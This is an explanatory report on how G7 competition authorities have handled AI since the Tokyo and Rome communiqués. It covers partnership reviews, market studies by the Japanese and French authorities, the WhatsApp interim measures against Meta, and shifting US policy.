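Under the principle of transparency and accountability, developers would tell users what kinds of data trained a model, where the data came from, and how reliable the model is. Transparency can also protect the people who supply the data. The French authority had already found that Google used publishers' and news agencies' content for its Gemini model (formerly Bard) without notifying them or giving them an effective way to opt out.

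### Remedies and public supercomputers

In Tokyo, the officials had mentioned "honing approaches to remedies", the measures authorities impose to repair a market, and they returned to the subject in Rome. Authorities can order a company to change its behaviour, for instance by giving rivals access to an input on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms, or to change its structure, for instance by selling a business. Norton Rose Fulbright argued that authorities already have all the powers they need to impose such remedies, and that opening an investigation is sometimes enough to persuade a platform to offer access voluntarily. The firm expected monitoring to be the difficult part because AI products change so quickly. An order that guarantees access to one version of a model is of little use after a better version replaces it, which may happen within a few months.

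The communiqué also has a passage on public access to supercomputers. Universities and start-ups could use public machines instead of renting computing power from a competitor. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* supports shared facilities if they allocate access transparently and do not reproduce existing inequalities. Such facilities are more likely to help with research and smaller models than with the largest ones, given that the biggest technology firms spend hundreds of billions of dollars each year.

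The officials were still cautious about new legislation, writing only that AI-specific regulation "may help" to make AI systems safe and trustworthy. According to Hogan Lovells, they also wanted competition authorities to work with other regulators so that new rules would account for their effect on market entry. The G7 agencies had warned in 2019 that regulation could entrench incumbents. AI safety rules could do so too, because a $5 million compliance bill is trivial for a company the size of Microsoft but could put a start-up out of business.

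### Commitments and criticism

The Rome communiqué is more detailed than the Tokyo one but no more binding. Mintz found no concrete policy proposals or enforcement actions in it. The officials "aim to take steps" against incumbents that shut out competitors, promise to "remain vigilant" about choice, and use qualifiers such as "where appropriate".

The law firms nevertheless told their clients to take the text seriously. Mintz suggested that issuing a joint document can matter as much as what it says. Mondaq's *US DOJ and FTC Join G7 Competition Authorities* described the communiqué as a strong sign that the American agencies and their foreign counterparts intended to take more enforcement action against AI companies.

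Norton Rose Fulbright was more critical of the principles on openness, interoperability and transparency. It wrote that they raised "substantial questions" about data privacy and security, and would affect the value of a company's investment. If a developer spends heavily on a dataset and then has to share it, other companies have less reason to assemble the next one. The officials' promise to scrutinise claims about privacy and security addresses part of this objection, but not the concern about investment.

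A harsher criticism dates from July and concerns the joint statement, but most of it applies equally to the Rome text. In *Competition Regulators Should Exercise Caution Against Speculative Concerns* (2024), Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, an American think tank, argued that the market was still competitive and dynamic, contrary to the regulators' fears. Castro called the demand for interoperability vague and the scrutiny of deals short of a merger "misguided", and suspected the regulators of trying to justify their recent inquiries after the fact. Castro also warned that intervention could weaken American companies against Chinese ones.

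On the day the Rome summit ended, Andreas Mundt of the Bundeskartellamt acknowledged AI's "enormous potential" but said that the risks to competition and other areas "cannot be ignored". This was a loose reply to Castro's criticism, though Mundt did not direct it at him in particular, and it did not address the complaint about vagueness. The Rome communiqué did little to address that complaint either, since it set no technical standard for interoperability. Castro's objection to scrutiny of partnerships now looks weaker, because the FTC staff's study of January 2025 revealed contract terms that outsiders could hardly have discovered without an inquiry.

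## What have the G7 authorities done about AI since?

G7 competition officials have met twice since the Rome summit, in Ottawa in October 2025 and in Paris in December 2026. They have done most of their work on AI between these meetings, under national or EU law. They have reviewed partnerships, studied AI markets and, less often, brought cases against companies.

### Ottawa and algorithmic pricing

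Canada's Competition Bureau and its Department of Innovation, Science and Economic Development hosted the Ottawa summit on 1 and 2 October 2025. The main subject was algorithmic pricing, which the Tokyo communiqué had covered in one sentence. According to Competition Bureau Canada's *Canada hosts G7 Summit discussing competition issues related to algorithmic pricing* (2025), the delegates compared recent cases and methods of detecting harmful pricing software. At Canada's request, the OECD had prepared a background note, *Algorithmic pricing and competition in G7 jurisdictions* (2025), on how G7 countries' laws and enforcement deal with AI-enabled pricing.

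Several authorities were already working on the subject. The Canadian bureau had opened a public consultation in June 2025 and was investigating Kalibrate, which advises petrol stations on prices and shows them information about their competitors. The Italian authority was studying pricing algorithms in the airline industry under a new procedure that lets it impose remedies at the end of a market study.

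The Canadian release announces the OECD note and a new edition of the compendium, but does not mention a communiqué. It lists delegates from every G7 member except the United States, whose absence it does not explain. The two American agencies, the FTC and the Justice Department, each contributed a chapter to the compendium, so they had not withdrawn from the group's work.

In the compendium's common chapters, the G7 competition authorities discussed AI mainly in relation to data. The data that large platforms collect from their users helps them develop AI and could also strengthen their market position. The authorities reported closer scrutiny of takeovers involving new competitors or companies with significant data. They did not discuss AI chips or partnerships in these chapters, and they referred to the earlier compendiums but not the Tokyo and Rome communiqués. Benoît Cœuré, whose authority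 would host the next meeting, called the G7 "uniquely appropriate for exploring wide-ranging issues" in the Autorité de la concurrence's version of the Ottawa release (2025). Exploring issues is a more modest aim than the commitments of 2023 and 2024.

### Paris and the key inputs

The Paris summit on 4 December 2026 returned to the central concern of the Tokyo warning, key inputs into AI. The Autorité and the DGCCRF, the competition and consumer directorate of the French economy ministry, hosted it. The Autorité de la concurrence (2026) had explained the choice of topic in its annual report that summer, arguing that the concentration of data, computing power, cloud infrastructure, energy and talent in a few hands could have a lasting effect on market structure. The officials in Tokyo had named only three inputs, and those in Rome had added chips and energy.

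The Autorité's short notices from that day, *G7 French Presidency hosts Competition Summit regarding key inputs into Artificial Intelligence* (2026) and its French counterpart, *La France accueille le Sommet des autorités de concurrence du G7* (2026), confirm that government representatives attended alongside the authorities. They do not list the delegations or make clear whether the summit adopted a third communiqué.

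LexBlog reported that the 2025–2026 programme of France's competition authority would extend its earlier work on AI to energy, one of the newer inputs. In the resulting study, the authority found that growing demand for electricity from AI providers and data centres could lead to competition problems, according to *Energy use by AI companies sparks antitrust concerns by French watchdog* (Newman, 2025). A company that reserves grid connections and power early through long-term contracts can leave a later competitor waiting, even if the competitor has the money and the chips.

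### Reviews of AI partnerships

The officials had warned in Tokyo that incumbents could strengthen their market power through partnerships. The first decision came a week later, on 15 November 2023, when the Bundeskartellamt announced that it could not review Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI under German merger law. Microsoft had gained significant influence over OpenAI through its investment in 2019, but OpenAI did not then have the substantial operations in Germany that the law required. The authority added that it might have to look again if Microsoft increased its influence.

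The CMA examined more of these arrangements than any other G7 authority. Before it can assess whether a deal harms competition under British merger law, it must establish that one company has gained at least "material influence" over another's policy. The deal must also be large enough, measured by the target's British turnover or the two companies' combined share of supply.

| Authority | Arrangement | Decision | Outcome |
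|---|---|---|---|
| Bundeskartellamt | Microsoft and OpenAI | November 2023 | No review: OpenAI had too little business in Germany in 2019 |
| CMA | Microsoft and Mistral | May 2024 | No review: no material influence |
| CMA | Microsoft and Inflection | September 2024 | Reviewed and cleared |
| CMA | Amazon and Anthropic | September 2024 | No review: Anthropic's British business was too small |
| CMA | Google and Anthropic | November 2024 | No review: no material influence |
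| CMA | Microsoft and OpenAI | March 2025 | No review: Microsoft had not moved from influence to control |

The OpenAI inquiry took the longest, about fifteen months. The CMA concluded that Microsoft had held material influence over OpenAI since 2019, so it had to decide whether Microsoft had since acquired control. OpenAI had recently come to rely less on Microsoft for computing power, which counted against a finding of control. The CMA's head of mergers cautioned that the decision did not clear the partnership of competition concerns, because the authority had settled only whether it could investigate.

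The FTC chose to study partnerships instead of reviewing them as mergers. In January 2024 it sent orders to Microsoft, Amazon, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, using its power to demand documents from companies without suspecting them of a violation. The resulting staff report of January 2025 described restrictive contract terms and flows of confidential information. The inquiry was the only one of these exercises to give the public a detailed account of the contracts' terms.

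These decisions turned on national rules about influence, turnover and timing, and there is no sign that the Tokyo communiqué changed any of them.

### Market studies

The officials also promised in Tokyo to build up their knowledge of new technologies, and they have kept this promise most consistently. The Japan Fair Trade Commission published a discussion paper on generative AI in October 2024 and invited comments. It received 712 responses in seven weeks and interviewed about 50 companies, experts and government bodies. The result was *生成AIに関する実態調査報告書ver.1.0* (2025), a fact-finding report whose stated purpose was to keep competition fair and free in Japan's own AI markets. The title includes "ver.1.0" because the commission planned to keep revising the report as the market changed.

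Japan published another, more pointed report in April 2026. According to *Big Tech generative AI practices emerge as antitrust concerns, Japan study finds* (Sakamaki, 2026), the authority raised concerns about AI built into smartphone operating systems. It also warned that dominant cloud providers could shut out rivals through their AI products and licensing practices, and cited its continuing investigation of Microsoft. The report applies the concerns about tying and self-preferencing in paragraph 12 of the Tokyo text to particular products.

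The French authority's opinion of June 2024 examined the resources needed to train generative models. Its *Opinion 26-A-05 of July 17, 2026* (2026) examined AI agents, systems that can plan and carry out a series of tasks for a user. According to PPC Land's *France flags lock-in risk as OpenAI, Google, Anthropic hold 84%*, the inquiry began on 8 January 2026 and the opinion runs to more than 3,700 pages with its annexes. The authority built its own agents, put 550 queries to them, and received about 40 contributions to a public consultation.

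In its summary of the opinion, *AI agents*, the Autorité reported that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic together held more than 84% of the market. The market is therefore concentrated among "a few players", the phrase used in Tokyo. But two of the three are young companies, so the figure doesn't show that the old incumbents dominate.

The authority found that entering this market is easier than training a model, since a developer can build an agent on someone else's model, including open-source models that cloud companies offer. Growing is much harder. Google can put its agent into products people already use, whereas a newcomer has to pay to reach them. The newcomer also has to pay for inference, the computing needed each time a model answers. Over time, inference costs far more than training, and the cost rises with every additional user. Agents need more inference than chatbots because they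 work through a task in several steps. A start-up can therefore enter cheaply but become more dependent on its computing supplier as it grows.

The Autorité also worried that agents could harm other businesses. Agents send online shops less than 5% of their traffic today, but could account for 20% to 25% by 2030. A shop would then depend on how an agent ranks its products, and the agent's developer might favour its own services or those of a partner. Users might also be reluctant to switch agents, because an agent that has kept their history gives more personal answers than a new one.

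The Autorité mostly recommended using existing law. Most of those consulted wanted a stable set of rules, partly because new ones would take too long to write. The Autorité did ask for particular vigilance over large digital companies' investments in competing agent developers. It also suggested that the European Commission consider bringing marketplaces for AI models under the Digital Markets Act. The concerns in the summary resemble those in the Tokyo and Rome communiqués, but the summary does not mention the G7 and gives no evidence that the communiqués prompted the study.

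Other authorities did less of this work. Shoosmiths' *AI and competition law* (2025) reports that the Bundeskartellamt convened experts in June 2025 to discuss cloud providers, data barriers and partnerships. It also says that the CMA, which had led the field in 2023, had published nothing on AI and competition since April 2024. That overlooks the CMA's decisions on individual partnerships, but it fairly describes the CMA's general work on AI markets in that period.

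### Cases about conduct

The case closest to the Tokyo warning concerns WhatsApp. In July 2025 the Italian authority opened an investigation into Meta, which it suspected of abusing its dominance by building its Meta AI assistant into the messaging service. Meta then changed its terms for businesses so that companies offering general-purpose chatbots could no longer reach users through WhatsApp. The authority widened its investigation in November and in December ordered Meta to suspend the new terms. The European Commission opened its own case that month. By July 2026 the Commission had also imposed interim measures, which the Autorité de la concurrence said were meant to restore competitors' free access to WhatsApp.

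Free access matters because a high enough fee could keep competitors out as effectively as a ban. Interim measures are temporary orders that protect competition while a case continues, and they do not establish that Meta broke the law. Both authorities acted under the ordinary prohibition on abuse of dominance, as the officials in Tokyo had said they could.

Meta AI had gained little chatbot traffic from its place in WhatsApp, so it is unclear how much rival chatbots need WhatsApp. Access may matter more to smaller developers, who would otherwise have to persuade people to install another app. The authorities are also concerned about the future, because an assistant inside a service that people open many times a day could gain users even if it isn't the best.

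The earlier French case that covered Google's use of news content for its AI model ended in a €250 million fine in March 2024. The Autorité de la concurrence (2025) described itself as one of the first competition authorities in the world to punish a practice linked to training an AI model. But Google was fined for breaking commitments it had made to news publishers, so the decision did not set a general rule about training data.

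Governments also carried out their Tokyo commitment to develop new rules, although the rules were not specific to AI. Britain passed the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act in 2024, and Japan adopted an ex-ante law on smartphone software. In October 2025, the CMA used its new powers to give Google strategic market status in search. The designation covers the AI-generated summaries in Google's results but not the separate Gemini assistant.

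### The change in American policy

FTC chair Lina Khan joined the other officials in issuing the communiqué at the end of the Rome summit. Three months later a new administration took office in Washington with different priorities. In January 2025 President Trump signed an order to remove barriers to American leadership in AI. In its AI Action Plan, published that July, the administration told the FTC to review investigations begun under its predecessor so that they would not "unduly burden AI innovation". In August Trump revoked President Biden's 2021 order on promoting competition across the economy.

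In February 2025 the administration also threatened tariffs in response to foreign digital taxes and regulations on American technology companies, and singled out the EU's Digital Markets Act. It was opposing the kind of ex-ante regulation that the officials had welcomed in Tokyo.

In the United States, the FTC continued a broad investigation of Microsoft that it had opened in late 2024, and the Justice Department reached a settlement with RealPage that limits how its software uses landlords' confidential data. The agencies still discuss AI with their European counterparts. Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk* reported that a senior American official wanted to hear more about possible collaborations on AI safety before deciding whether they were a problem. Neither communiqué addressed the conflict these can create. If competing developers agree to delay a dangerous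 model, they may make the public safer, but they are also agreeing to restrict what they sell.

Other G7 members have become more worried about depending on American companies at all. In June 2026 Anthropic took down its most advanced models after the American government barred foreigners from using them. Chan (2026), in *AI executives gather at G7 as Europeans seek checks on American dominance*, reported that Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, concluded from this that countries needed to "build out and diversify". This concern differs from the one raised in Tokyo, because strong competition among American companies would satisfy a competition authority but would not reassure a government that fears losing access.

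All of this makes a joint position harder to reach. The G7 adopts its texts by consensus, and most of the companies concerned are American, so a communiqué without the United States would carry much less weight. A text that Washington could accept today would probably endorse enforcing existing law and avoid praising new regulation. Such a text might still cover a lot, since existing law applies to most of the conduct described in the Tokyo communiqué.

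### Study and enforcement

The authorities could be criticized for studying AI more than they enforced the law. The Japanese and French authorities alone published several long reports. None of the partnership reviews in the table ended with a prohibition or a condition. The main orders against a company over its AI assistant concerned WhatsApp and came more than two years after the Tokyo summit.

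Some of the deals fell outside merger law, though the usual defence is that many did. Anthropic's British business was too small in 2024 for the CMA to review Amazon's investment. Microsoft's influence over OpenAI fell outside it because the CMA normally has only four months to act after a completed deal becomes public, and that period had ended long before ChatGPT made OpenAI important. To intervene in time, an authority would have had to see the danger in 2019, when OpenAI was a research laboratory with hardly any products.

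But the defence covers only mergers, and not all of them, since the CMA was able to review the Inflection deal and cleared it. Authorities could also have challenged restrictive contracts under the ordinary competition rules, but the FTC staff did not say they had found that the terms shut out competitors. Authorities may therefore have brought no cases partly because there was no harm they could prove.

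Market studies can also lead to enforcement. LexBlog noted that the French authority's studies had led to investigations, including one of the graphics card sector. But that case shows that enforcement can be slow. French officials carried out a surprise inspection in September 2023, before the Tokyo summit, and the case was still open when the authority published its annual report two years later.

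The Italian authority moved much faster, suspending Meta's new terms about two months after Meta announced them. Interim measures like this fit the Tokyo communiqué's argument that enforcement must come before a market tips, but an authority that acts before finishing its investigation may turn out to be wrong.
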